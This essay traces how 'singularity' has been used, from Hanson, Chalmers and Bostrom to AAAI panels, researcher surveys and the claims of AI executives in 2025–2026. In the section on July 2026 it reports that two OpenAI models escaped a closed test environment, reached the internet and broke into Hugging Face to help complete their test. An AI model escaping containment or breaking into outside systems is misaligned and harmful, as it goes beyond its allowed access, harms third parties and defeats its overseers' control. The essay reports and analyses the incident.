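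Robin Hanson used the word for a sudden break with past trends. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he compared the coming change with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Econlib (2008) quotes his estimate that another such transition would make growth 60 to 250 times faster, so that the world economy would double every week to every month instead of every 15 years. These figures don't quite fit together, because 15 years divided by 250 and by 60 is about three weeks and three months. The range fits better with the 6.3-year doubling time in Hanson's model of a purely industrial economy, which gives 9 to 38 days. With either doubling time, he was forecasting growth beyond Vinge's "opaque wall".

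In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) attacked the practice of extending trends to make predictions. He reported that a person could send a computer 2 bits a minute through a brain interface in 2002 and 40 bits, or five letters, in 2006. Enthusiasts extended this trend and expected brain interfaces to match the speed of speech by 2020. At that pace, the rate would have grown another 36,000-fold by then, but Nordmann pointed out that sending each bit took great concentration and that faster electronics would not change this.

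Nordmann also denied that progress was accelerating. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, had lived to see electric light, cars, airplanes and antibiotics, and he thought the inventions of his own lifetime had changed people's lives less. Like Kurzweil's lists of milestones, this comparison depends on which inventions one chooses. His criticism of trends is stronger, but it does not apply to Good's argument, which relies on machines improving machines rather than on a trend.

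The magazine also asked prominent technologists for their opinions. Gordon Moore was a skeptic, although many enthusiasts cited his law about the number of transistors on a chip. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, thought a singularity was possible but doubted it would come within two centuries. John Casti, who builds computer simulations of complex human systems, thought the idea was sound and only the date was uncertain.

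Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, disliked the term. He thought a singularity required some quantity to become infinite, and he expected limits on resources to prevent runaway growth in intelligence. But he did expect people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, perhaps quickly, which would be a singularity by Vinge's definition.

Vinge wrote the closing article, in which he still thought the singularity would probably happen by 2030, barring catastrophes. In an excerpt on Gizmodo, he supports the possibility of a hard takeoff partly by citing the Slammer worm, a malicious program that spread across the internet very quickly. The worm is good evidence that software can spread fast, but it didn't become more capable as it copied itself.

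### The AAAI panel

Vinge recalled first using the term at AAAI's 1982 conference, and the association began its own study in 2008. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel of leading researchers and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI asked them to consider whether public anxieties about AI's long-term future were valid. AAAI's page *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 panelists, 19 of whom met at Asilomar, California, on February 21–22, 2009. The organizers chose Asilomar partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA.

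Horvitz and Selman's interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), associates the "technological singularity" with utopian expectations and with Kurzweil, and treats the intelligence explosion as a separate idea. The panel expressed "overall skepticism" about both ideas, and about people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. It suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and focusing on nearer problems such as privacy, criminal use of AI and legal liability.

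The report gives no probabilities and little argument for this conclusion. It describes AI's progress as relatively graceful and says researchers found the pace somewhat disappointing. Some panelists wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" and distinguish its possible forms, which would help show how likely each was. This is hard to reconcile with the plan to assure the public that such an event was unlikely, because the panel had not yet settled how to define it.

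The panel's final report had still not appeared when a 2012 book reprinted the interim one, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. In a reply printed with it, the computer scientist Itamar Arel argued that the panel's skepticism reflected frustration at the lack of a breakthrough. He thought one might come fairly soon, and gave deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, as an example of a promising approach. He warned that dismissing human-level AI could prove a historic mistake. Vinge replied more mildly, agreeing that software for human collaboration was important and noting that talk of the singularity was only partly about avoiding disaster.

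In the undated slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalls that in 2009 warnings had come from outside the field and had seemed alarmist. Five years later, "a good fraction" of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machines were at last beginning to see and hear. The core ideas of neural networks dated from the 1980s but had needed far more data and computing power. The advance followed a disappointing pace in 2009, and Selman adds that researchers had not predicted it and that many had abandoned neural networks.

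### Chalmers's argument

David Chalmers, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness, thought academic resistance to the subject was "a shame". Chalmers (2010) distinguished three uses of the word in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, which grew out of an invitation to the 2009 Singularity Summit. In the loose sense, ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence become infinite. In what he called the core sense, each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one, as Good had described, whether or not anything becomes infinite.

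Chalmers used the term only in its core sense, which gave him a definite claim to examine. But this sense required Good's loop of machines designing smarter machines, whereas Vinge had tied the word to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence by any means. It also left out Vinge's claim that people could not foresee what would follow.

He then defined three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" is more intelligent than any person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

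| Premise | Claim | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | People will create AI | Centuries |
| Extension | If there is AI, AI+ will follow | Decades |
| Amplification | If there is AI+, AI++ will follow | Decades |

Together, the premises imply that superintelligence will arrive within centuries. Each holds only "absent defeaters", Chalmers's term for anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. His examples were disasters, a lack of desire to build such machines, and active prevention. The qualification does not make the argument trivial, because not everything that would prevent a singularity counts as a defeater. If AI++ is impossible, for instance, the argument fails.

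Someone who gives the argument's first premise an 80 percent chance, and each later premise an 80 percent chance if the earlier ones hold, must give the conclusion at least a 51 percent chance. A critic who thinks superintelligence is very unlikely even without defeaters must therefore give at least one premise a chance well below 80 percent.

Chalmers supported the equivalence premise partly with an argument about closely simulating a brain on a computer. If the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate any machine, they will be able to build something that behaves roughly like a person. Roger Penrose had objected that thought depends on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce. Chalmers answered that people could then build artificial systems that used the same processes. John Searle had argued that a simulation might behave intelligently without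 having a mind. Chalmers avoided this objection by defining intelligence only in terms of behavior, since machines with superhuman abilities would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. This made much of the 2008 magazine debate irrelevant to his argument.

He thought human-level AI would more likely than not exist before 2100, but would have been surprised to see it by 2040. He distrusted forecasts based on hardware because he considered software the main difficulty.

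Chalmers based the extension premise on what he called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children produces human intelligence, but parents cannot adjust the process to get steadily more intelligent children. Programming and machine learning seem easier to improve. Brain simulation is a doubtful case, because a copy of a brain that nobody understands may be hard to improve. A fast copy could still research other methods, so the simulation argument supports the extension premise only indirectly.

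The amplification premise requires the improvement to continue. Chalmers assumed that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, so each generation can exceed the last by a similar proportion. He considered three kinds of obstacle:

- The structure of possible minds may prevent a runaway. Intelligence may have a limit not far above the human level, or each improvement may lead to a smaller one.
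- The ability that grows may not bring other important abilities with it. Machines might become ever better at designing machines without becoming much better at science or politics.
- Intelligent systems may have the ability to build better successors but not use it, because of one of the defeaters.

Chalmers's argument depends heavily on the assumption of proportionate gains, which Hanson and Vinge had disagreed about in 1998. Chalmers made this disputed step easier to see, but he could not show through philosophical analysis how much harder each improvement would be than the last.

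Chalmers's paper made the subject more respectable among philosophers. A symposium on the paper drew 26 contributions, and he thanked the contributors in his reply. The paper's entry on the Australian National University's research portal lists 427 citations and credits it with encouraging philosophers of mind to take the singularity more seriously.

### *Singularity Hypotheses*

In *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), Eden, Moor and colleagues tried to turn the idea into a claim that evidence could refute. They sent prospective authors fifteen questions, including what was accelerating, what evidence could count against a singularity and whether the term was appropriate. In their overview, they admitted that disagreement on such basic points raised doubts about whether the notion was coherent.

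"Singularity Hypotheses: An Overview," the introduction to a 2012 essay collection, distinguished two scenarios: machines become superintelligent, or people do by enhancing themselves. It treated acceleration and discontinuity as features of every singularity hypothesis. These criteria were broad enough for choosing the book's chapters, but they don't fit every use of the term. Kurzweil's curve of technological progress, for example, accelerates without a discontinuity.

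The volume covers a wide range of views. Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose research group helped develop modern neural networks, thought an intelligence explosion might come within decades. Dennis Bray, a biologist, thought copying a brain would require modeling much more than its neurons and their connections. Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti argued that progress was slowing. Diane Proudfoot compared belief in the singularity to the expectation of a coming paradise. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson accepted that complexity had been increasing faster and faster since the Big Bang, but saw no reason to think the next step would be more important than earlier ones. Most chapters come with a short reply, often from an opponent.

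Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote the opening chapter of the section on machine superintelligence. Its first page lists their employer as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute but gives an email address at singularity.org, which reflects the institute's old name. Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote mainly of an "intelligence explosion" because people associated "singularity" with several claims the two did not wish to defend, such as endless exponential growth. They also defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals efficiently in many settings, without reference to consciousness or human-like thought.

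Muehlhauser and Salamon also defended Chalmers's extendible methods against the computer scientist Drew McDermott. Most computer scientists believe that some problems have answers that are easy to check but impractical to find in large cases. McDermott argued that if this is true, no method is extendible. Muehlhauser and Salamon replied that he had set the standard too high. He required each improved program to solve every problem in a class of growing size within a reasonable time, but an intelligence explosion requires only that programs come to outperform people by a wide margin. Their reply is convincing on this point, because programs can do much better than people on a difficult class of problems even if it has no fast general solution.

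In an endorsement on the publisher's page for *Singularity Hypotheses*, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter welcomed the singularity as having finally become a "socially, philosophically, and scientifically acceptable topic". The endorsement was meant to help sell the book, but it suggests that academics had long considered the topic unacceptable.

### Why Bostrom set the word aside

In 1998, Nick Bostrom separated three claims within the term. He stopped using it for his argument in *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), the book that did most to bring the subject to a wider academic audience. He complained that writers had used the word "confusedly in many disparate senses" and that it had acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura" of technological utopianism. Most of these meanings had nothing to do with his subject, so he preferred more precise terms.

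Bostrom avoided the word "singularity" because its meaning was unclear and because of its reputation. He wanted readers to take seriously the danger that a superintelligent machine might pursue goals harmful to people, and a word associated with paradise was a poor name for that. He also did not want his argument to depend on growth curves. He cited Hanson's estimate that another change like the Industrial Revolution would make the world economy double about every two weeks, but wrote that there were stronger reasons to expect machine superintelligence.

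Bostrom's fourth chapter is titled "The kinetics of an intelligence explosion". In it, he describes the speed of improvement with a simple ratio:

dI/dt = O/R.

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is the effort put into improving it, weighted by quality, and R is "recalcitrance", how hard the system is to improve. Suppose the system does most of the design work itself, so that O grows in proportion to I. If R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If R falls in inverse proportion to I, then dI/dt is proportional to I², the equation for hyperbolic growth. Bostrom had dropped the word "singularity", but in this case his formula has one in the exact mathematical sense. If R rises as fast as O, intelligence grows only by a constant amount each year. To predict which case will occur, researchers would have to measure how O and R change as the system improves.

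Bostrom also divided takeoffs into more categories than Vinge had. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one lasts months or years, and a slow one lasts decades or centuries. Vinge's soft takeoff, which lasts several years, is moderate in Bostrom's terms.

Technical writers had other terms for parts of what people called the singularity:

| Term | What it names | What it leaves open |
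|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A mind well beyond the ablest people | How it arises, and how fast |
| Recursive self-improvement | AI helping to build better AI, which does the same | Whether the process speeds up or fades |
| Intelligence explosion | A runaway produced by that process | How long it takes and where it stops |
| Takeoff | The transition to superhuman intelligence | What causes it |

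None of these terms means a limit on what people can foresee, which was Vinge's reason for choosing "singularity".

### Surveys of researchers

A survey of authors from two major machine learning conferences of 2015, NeurIPS and ICML, gave a broader picture of opinion than the AAAI panel could. AI Impacts and its collaborators asked whether the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. In the question's version of the argument, AI does nearly all research and development, and the resulting feedback makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The answers were almost evenly spread:

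| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely | 12% |
| Likely | 17% |
| About even | 21% |
| Unlikely | 24% |
| Quite unlikely | 26% |

Half of the respondents gave the argument about an even chance or better, and only 29 percent thought it likely or quite likely. Each answer covered a range of 20 percentage points, and using the midpoints gives an average of about 43 percent. That is far above the low likelihood the AAAI panel had wanted to explain to the public. However, the panel had considered radical changes in general, while the survey question was about a tenfold increase in the speed of progress. Researchers could accept the argument for such an increase without expecting machines to be as far beyond people as people are beyond mice.

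AI Impacts repeated the question in 2023 in a larger survey of researchers who had published in six leading venues. Slightly more than half now gave the argument at least a roughly even chance of being right. The change was small, although language models had improved greatly since the earlier survey. The question did not include the word "singularity", so the answers give no evidence of how researchers felt about the term.

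### The vocabulary of 2025

AAAI examined the future of the field again in March 2025 with another presidential panel. The panel's report (AAAI, 2025) has a chapter on artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and another comparing public perceptions of AI with reality. None of its seventeen chapter titles includes "singularity", a word the association had put in quotation marks in 2009 to express its doubts.

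*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) divides the expected change into three parts. In the intelligence explosion, AI systems contribute ever more research effort. A technology explosion follows as that effort produces inventions, and an industrial explosion follows as automated production expands. One could therefore expect an intelligence explosion without an industrial one, for example if factories and power plants take much longer to build than software takes to improve. The chapter title "A century in a decade" means progress about ten times as fast as before, which is close to the threshold in the survey question.

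MacAskill and Moorhouse's subject overlaps with Kurzweil's, but they use the forecast for a different purpose. Much of their paper discusses challenges that governments and others could prepare for, including a takeover by AI, highly destructive technologies and the concentration of power in a few hands. They thus keep Good's mechanism but reject the strong form of Vinge's claim that the future is unpredictable.

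## How AI company leaders use the word

Many researchers had dropped the word "singularity" by the time the heads of technology companies began using it in public. In 2025 and 2026, several of these executives announced that the singularity was close or had already begun. They seldom defined the word, which meant superhuman intelligence, AI that speeds up AI research, a limit on how far ahead people can predict, or a jump in economic growth, depending on the speaker.

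### DeepMind at the 2010 summit

Two founders of DeepMind spoke at the Singularity Summit in August 2010, when their company was still unknown. The investor Peter Thiel had founded the conference with Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity Institute, according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*. At the 2009 summit, Thiel said he was less afraid of a robot uprising than of the singularity taking too long to arrive, because the world needed new technology to prevent economic decline.

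According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, Demis Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation, mainly because he wanted one minute with Thiel. In his talk on building artificial general intelligence (AGI), he argued that researchers should copy the brain's general methods rather than write down every rule of thought or reproduce every connection between neurons. DeepMind first appeared in public as a logo in the corner of his opening slide.

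His co-founder Shane Legg spoke about measuring intelligence. A member of the audience recalls in Bayesian Investor's *Quantifying Artificial Intelligence* (2010) that Legg presented a mathematical definition of intelligence and a test that ran an AI program through more than 1,000 environments. Neither man used "singularity" in the title of his talk, according to the list in *Some Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up*. They seem to have been more interested in the summit's audience and money than in using the term.

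Business Insider reported that Hassabis caught Thiel's interest at a party at Thiel's home by talking about the bishop and the knight in chess, and that Thiel later invested about $2.25 million. Hodson gives the sum as £1.4 million, about the same at the time, out of the £2 million that DeepMind raised. Thiel, a patron of the singularity movement, thus supplied 70 percent of that early funding for a company that became one of the leading AI laboratories. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million.

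### Altman's changing position

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has described humanity's position relative to the singularity in four ways in two years. The first was a six-word story he posted on X on January 4, 2025: "near the singularity; unclear which side." A few minutes later, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman rings in 2025 with cryptic, concerning tweet*, he said the story was about either the hypothesis that people live in a computer simulation or the impossibility of knowing when the critical moment of a takeoff happens.

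In his second explanation, Altman suggested that people may cross the singularity without noticing. This is a different limit on knowledge from Vinge's, which was on seeing beyond the singularity. Altman offered no evidence that a takeoff was near, and the post was partly a joke.

Altman was more definite in his essay *The Gentle Singularity*, published on June 10, 2025, which opens: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He wrote that AI systems were already smarter than people in many ways, and that scientists reported being two or three times more productive than before. Most importantly, he wrote, researchers could use AI to do AI research faster. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but acknowledged that it was not the same as a system rewriting its own code without help.

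In the essay, Altman used "singularity" mainly to mean AI that speeds up AI research, but also two other feedback loops, in which revenue from AI pays for more data centers and robots might one day build more robots. He used "event horizon" to mean a point of no return rather than a limit on foresight, since he went on to forecast what lay beyond it. He expected systems that could find new insights in 2026, which came true, and robots that could do real-world tasks in 2027.

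He also wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit" along a smooth exponential curve, which always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. This explains why life in 2025 felt normal, but it also makes the claim hard to test, because if the curve looks the same from every point, neither a normal year nor a startling one is evidence of whether a singularity is happening.

Fortune (2025) interpreted the event horizon as the point at which AI begins to improve itself, and wrote that new research might support Altman. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi objected to the word "gentle". He thought Altman's essay tried to persuade readers that all would be well when "the default is for everything to be not fine".

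Altman took a third position on the podcast *Relentless*, in an episode released on July 25, 2026. "We're now, like, in the singularity," he said, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). He added that he and his colleagues used to talk about this moment over lunch, but not seriously. In the published excerpts, he describes how the moment feels to him and cites no measurement or result.

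By December he was again describing the singularity as still to come. On the a16z podcast, released on December 6, he said that "the SF crowd", presumably San Francisco's AI community, was right that "we are on the eve of the singularity". Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, quotes his reasons, which were that current models could already make new discoveries and that the next ones, with enough computing power, might invent things that had been impossible before, perhaps even space elevators or nanobots.

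This time Altman came close to Vinge's limit on foresight. According to APPSO's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜* (2026), a Chinese account of the conversation, he said history was no longer a reliable guide. He wanted a limit on how far AI may surpass people, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). He and Greg Brockman, another founder of OpenAI, had proposed such limits a week earlier.

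Altman thinks companies and governments could postpone the point beyond which the future can't be predicted. Vinge had thought that competition would defeat any ban. Altman argued that the same limits must apply to all laboratories, and he called this a regretful conclusion for a "natural-born tech accelerationist". He did not think the limits had to be permanent, because people would get smarter too.

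Altman's July and December statements conflict if taken literally. They are compatible if by "singularity" he meant a period of rapid change in July and full recursive self-improvement in December, which he described as a button not yet pushed. In that case, he changed his definition within five months. Sanders points out that the singularity has no agreed threshold that anyone could measure.

### The break-in of July 2026 and the objections to it

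A few days before the July podcast appeared, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for material that could help them complete their test.

Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who later became Altman's rival, replied to a post about this and other recent advances with "We are in the Singularity". Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports that he had been making the same argument since January and quotes a fuller version: "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity."

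Of the leaders' statements, Musk's comes closest to Vinge's meaning because it refers to superhuman ability. But "at many things" is too vague, since Musk did not say which abilities count or how many are needed. Calculators have long been superhuman at arithmetic, and Deep Blue was superhuman at chess in 1997.

Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, rejected the conclusion people had drawn from the break-in. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, that an AI escaping control would be only one part of a singularity. The other part would be an AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself, "and that didn't happen at all". The models were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

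Jackson was right that the break-in shows a program doesn't need superhuman intelligence to get out of a badly secured test environment. But Jackson's test for a singularity differs from Vinge's. Vinge expected that people would lose control of superhuman machines as a result of the machines' intelligence. A machine that designed better machines on request and never chose a goal of its own could still bring about a singularity in Vinge's sense.

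Altman had partly answered this objection in his essay the year before, where he argued that the change would come while people remained in charge and daily life looked ordinary. On that view, OpenAI's ability to switch the models off is not evidence against him. Quiroz-Gutierrez noticed a weakness in this view, which is that every new ability can then count as another sign that the singularity has arrived.

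Since the speakers rarely defined the word, reporters supplied their own, differing definitions. ABC News defined the singularity as the point at which AI can improve itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez called it AI that surpasses humans, and Sanders described it as a point where AI escapes human control and comprehension. Quiroz-Gutierrez also credited Kurzweil with the idea of an unmistakable break after which nobody can predict progress, but Kurzweil had described a smooth curve and made forecasts for the years after the singularity.

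### Hassabis's foothills

Hassabis used a more cautious metaphor. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published on June 18, he said that in ten years people would realize they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity". The metaphor implies that the singularity had not yet happened when he spoke.

For Hassabis the mountain is AGI, which he describes as having ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) reports that he had long predicted AGI in five to ten years, but shortened his forecast to three to five years at the start of 2026 and to two to three in October.

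He has also proposed a test for it, which most of the others have not done. Researchers would train an AI only on what people knew before 1901 and see whether it could produce Einstein's 1905 results, including special relativity and the explanation of the photoelectric effect, without hints. The test measures originality, which he thinks current systems lack. It sets a high standard for "general" intelligence, because a machine that passed would have matched one of the ablest people who ever lived.

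Hassabis repeated the foothills remark at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on December 3, 2026. By then he had handed over the daily running of Google DeepMind and become its chairman. According to 虎嗅网's *诺奖得主哈萨比斯最新访谈* (2026), he said he made the change because AGI was near and he wanted time for strategy, governance and drug research. The move is good evidence that he believes his forecast, though not that it is correct. He also said that the models still make mistakes on basic problems and cannot come up with an original conjecture of the quality of the Riemann hypothesis.

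### Stripe's New Year's Day

The payments company Stripe dated the start of the singularity to January 1, 2026. In February, its chief executive, Patrick Collison, said that people would look back on the first quarter of that year as the first quarter of the singularity. In late April he opened a company conference by declaring it "day 119 of the singularity", as he recalled the next day in Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*. On August 19 he and two colleagues wrote to investors, "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity".

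The letter, Stripe (2026), offers as evidence one break in long-run trends, "a huge increase in the rate of new firm creation". This economic meaning of the term is related to the one Robin Hanson used in 2008, but Hanson was describing a world economy that doubles in weeks or months. Stripe asks readers to imagine a world economy of a quadrillion dollars, roughly ten times the present one, but doesn't say when. At 3 percent growth a year, the economy would reach that size in just under 80 years without a singularity. Reaching it in ten years would require growth of 26 percent a year.

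A rise in the number of new firms is an important economic change, and AI may well be the cause, since one person can now write software that used to take a team. But cheap tools can have this effect without being more intelligent than their users, as the web did in the 1990s. Stripe's evidence also comes from its own customers. Stripe acknowledges in the letter that innovative firms are more likely to choose it, but uses this to explain their fast growth, not the rise in new firms.

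Reporters mostly objected to the source of the claim. Gizmodo's *What If This Was How You Found Out The Singularity Has Begun?* pointed out that those announcing a singularity were "people with money riding on it" or people who move that money. TechSpot assumed that Stripe was using a different definition. *The Silicon God Delusion* complained of vague ideas "stated with axiomatic certainty". That last criticism is only partly fair, because the letter calls the term "fuzzy" and says that nobody can know in detail how AI will change the world.

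The claim helped Stripe present its private ownership as a growing advantage in an unpredictable time. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) took this to mean that a stock market listing remained on indefinite hold. The letter also reports half-year revenue growth of 41 percent in the usual way. A company that still reports and plans like this has not had to discard its models of the world, which Vinge expected people would have to do.

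Collison's guests in April were less sure of the word. Daniel Gross, who works on computing strategy at Meta, said that "we don't really know what a singularity is", or whether it would raise or lower prices. His colleague Nat Friedman agreed that the singularity had begun but called this "the slow part", because improving the models still depends on people who hold meetings, make mistakes and need sleep. He said every AI laboratory was trying to remove those people from the process.

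### Clark's lecture to the IMF

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the most carefully argued of these claims. On October 17, 2026, he told economists, bankers and officials at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok that "the singularity is here." He published the text of the lecture, "Inside the Event Horizon," two days later in *Import AI 477* (Clark 2026).

Clark defined the singularity as a time when AI drastically speeds up science and technology as a whole, so that people find it hard to keep up. He then quoted Vinge's 1993 essay on what happens when greater-than-human intelligence drives progress. Clark's own definition doesn't mention greater-than-human intelligence, although the passage he quoted begins with it.

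His evidence came from mathematics, biology and robotics. AI systems had proposed solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, including one of the Millennium Prize problems, and had often supplied the central insight. Biologists had used AI to design viruses from scratch and find drug candidates. Robotic AI systems could increasingly operate laboratory equipment by themselves, which would speed up experiments.

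Clark described these results as "the first signs" that AI "may be capable" of science at the frontier. That is a more modest claim than "the singularity is here", as is the statement in his introduction to the published text that the world is in the "early stages". He forecasts that science as a whole will speed up in the coming years. The examples make this plausible, but they are individual achievements and do not measure the pace of science.

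He did address the problem that new ideas are getting harder to find. He said this is why each researcher's productivity has fallen for half a century, even as countries have employed more and more researchers. As in Hanson's 1998 objection, progress will speed up only if AI adds research effort faster than the problems get harder.

Clark does not think that AI can design its own successors yet. In June he had said that recursive self-improvement might arrive this decade, and named 2028 when pressed, according to Wisdom of Crowds. So for him the singularity began before AI could do this, whereas for Altman in December that step still lay ahead. Clark's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers to speak of "the AI exponential", according to Axios, and this is the more exact term for a curve that never reaches infinity.

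### The claims against Vinge's test

Vinge's essay contains a usable test for the singularity. Greater-than-human intelligence must exist, and it must be the main source of new advances. None of the leaders offered evidence that both conditions had been met.

| Speaker | Claim | Main meaning | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, January 2025 | Near it, side unclear | A takeoff whose start nobody can identify | None |
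| Altman, June 2025 | Past the event horizon | AI speeding up AI research | Productivity of scientists, AI used in AI research |
| Hassabis, June and December 2026 | In the foothills | The approach of AGI | His forecast of AGI within a few years |
| Altman, July 2026 | In it | Not defined | His own impression |
| Musk, July 2026 | In it | Superhuman intelligence | Ability "at many things" |
| Stripe, August 2026 | Began on January 1 | Economic growth | New firms |
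| Clark, October 2026 | Here | Faster science | Results in three fields |
| Altman, December 2026 | On its eve | Prediction horizon, recursive self-improvement | Discoveries by current models |

Mathematics provides the best evidence for the first part. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, appeared in November 2026. The best mathematicians had been unable to prove this conjecture about prime numbers since 1859. The same month, Sanjeev Khanna and two colleagues published a fast method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. According to Scott Aaronson (November 2026) in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, they wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". OpenAI and Anthropic also found weaknesses that generations of specialists had missed in the mathematics behind internet encryption.

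A machine that solves what the best people could not is superhuman at that task. By that measure, AI had met the first half of Vinge's test in parts of mathematics by the end of 2026, and was arguably meeting the second half too. It had not met the stricter standard Vinge set in 2007, which required beings who surpass people in every intellectual and creative dimension. In Hassabis's example, AI could help prove the Riemann hypothesis, but he did not think it could have proposed it.

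The second half of the test matters most in AI research, because Vinge expected superhuman minds to create even better ones in less and less time. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People supervised that work, and the estimate is rough because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

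The rise is remarkable, but it cannot continue at the same rate. The share grew at least 26-fold in six months, and an exponential curve at that pace would pass 100 percent by the middle of November. Nor does a share of the work translate directly into speed. Suppose AI takes over a share s of the work and does it instantly, while the rest takes as long as before. Research then becomes faster by a factor of

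1/(1 − s).

With s at 0.26, research goes 1.35 times as fast, and for it to go ten times as fast, s would have to reach 0.9. The real effect could be larger, since AI also helps with the work that people lead, or smaller, since AI's own share takes time and people have to check it. Still, the formula shows why a laboratory can hand over a quarter of its research to AI without speeding up dramatically.

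The amount of code is an even less reliable guide. Clark told the IMF that Anthropic's researchers produced almost 10 times as much code as in the company's first four years. In the same month, the company put its engineers' daily output at over 45 times the 2024 level, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026). The two figures use different baselines and perhaps different groups of staff, and neither measures how much faster the models improved.

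Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*). Its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and organizational investment.

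But six weeks later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026). He used the term broadly to mean AI that helps build its successors. His remark and the October report can both be true if AI research is getting harder, because the laboratory may then need AI's help just to keep its old pace, as Hanson thought had happened in chip design. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing something newer than the report covered, though a remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measurement.

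In the summer of 2026, according to Axios, people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the huge computing systems that train new models. On the public evidence, greater-than-human intelligence had begun to drive progress in parts of mathematics and was a fast-growing contributor to AI research. That fits Hassabis's foothills and Altman's "eve" better than it fits unqualified claims that the singularity is here.

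### Vinge's dates

Vinge expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, a period that ended in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. The model wrote fluently and passed many examinations, but it was well below the most capable people in most fields. This forecast was too early. Although Vinge had predicted only the "means", and the basic methods behind the models of 2026 already existed, those models also needed further advances in training and much more computing power.

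Vinge's more careful forecast, a range from 2005 to 2030, could still prove right, with four years left at the end of 2026. A 25-year range is easier to hit than a single date, but it was bold in 1993, because many experts expected human-level machines much later or never.

Several of the leaders' own forecasts fall inside Vinge's range, including Clark's of 2028 and Hassabis's of two to three years from October 2026, which ends in late 2029. These forecasts don't independently confirm Vinge's, because both men lead companies that gain from the expectation, and the summit where Hassabis found his first major investor had grown out of Vinge's idea. Hassabis was also forecasting AGI rather than superhuman intelligence. If AGI arrives in 2029 and superhuman machines take several more years, Vinge's range will have ended slightly too early.

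Vinge also predicted that the human era would end shortly after people could create superhuman intelligence. He gave no separate date for this, so nobody can test the prediction until such intelligence exists.
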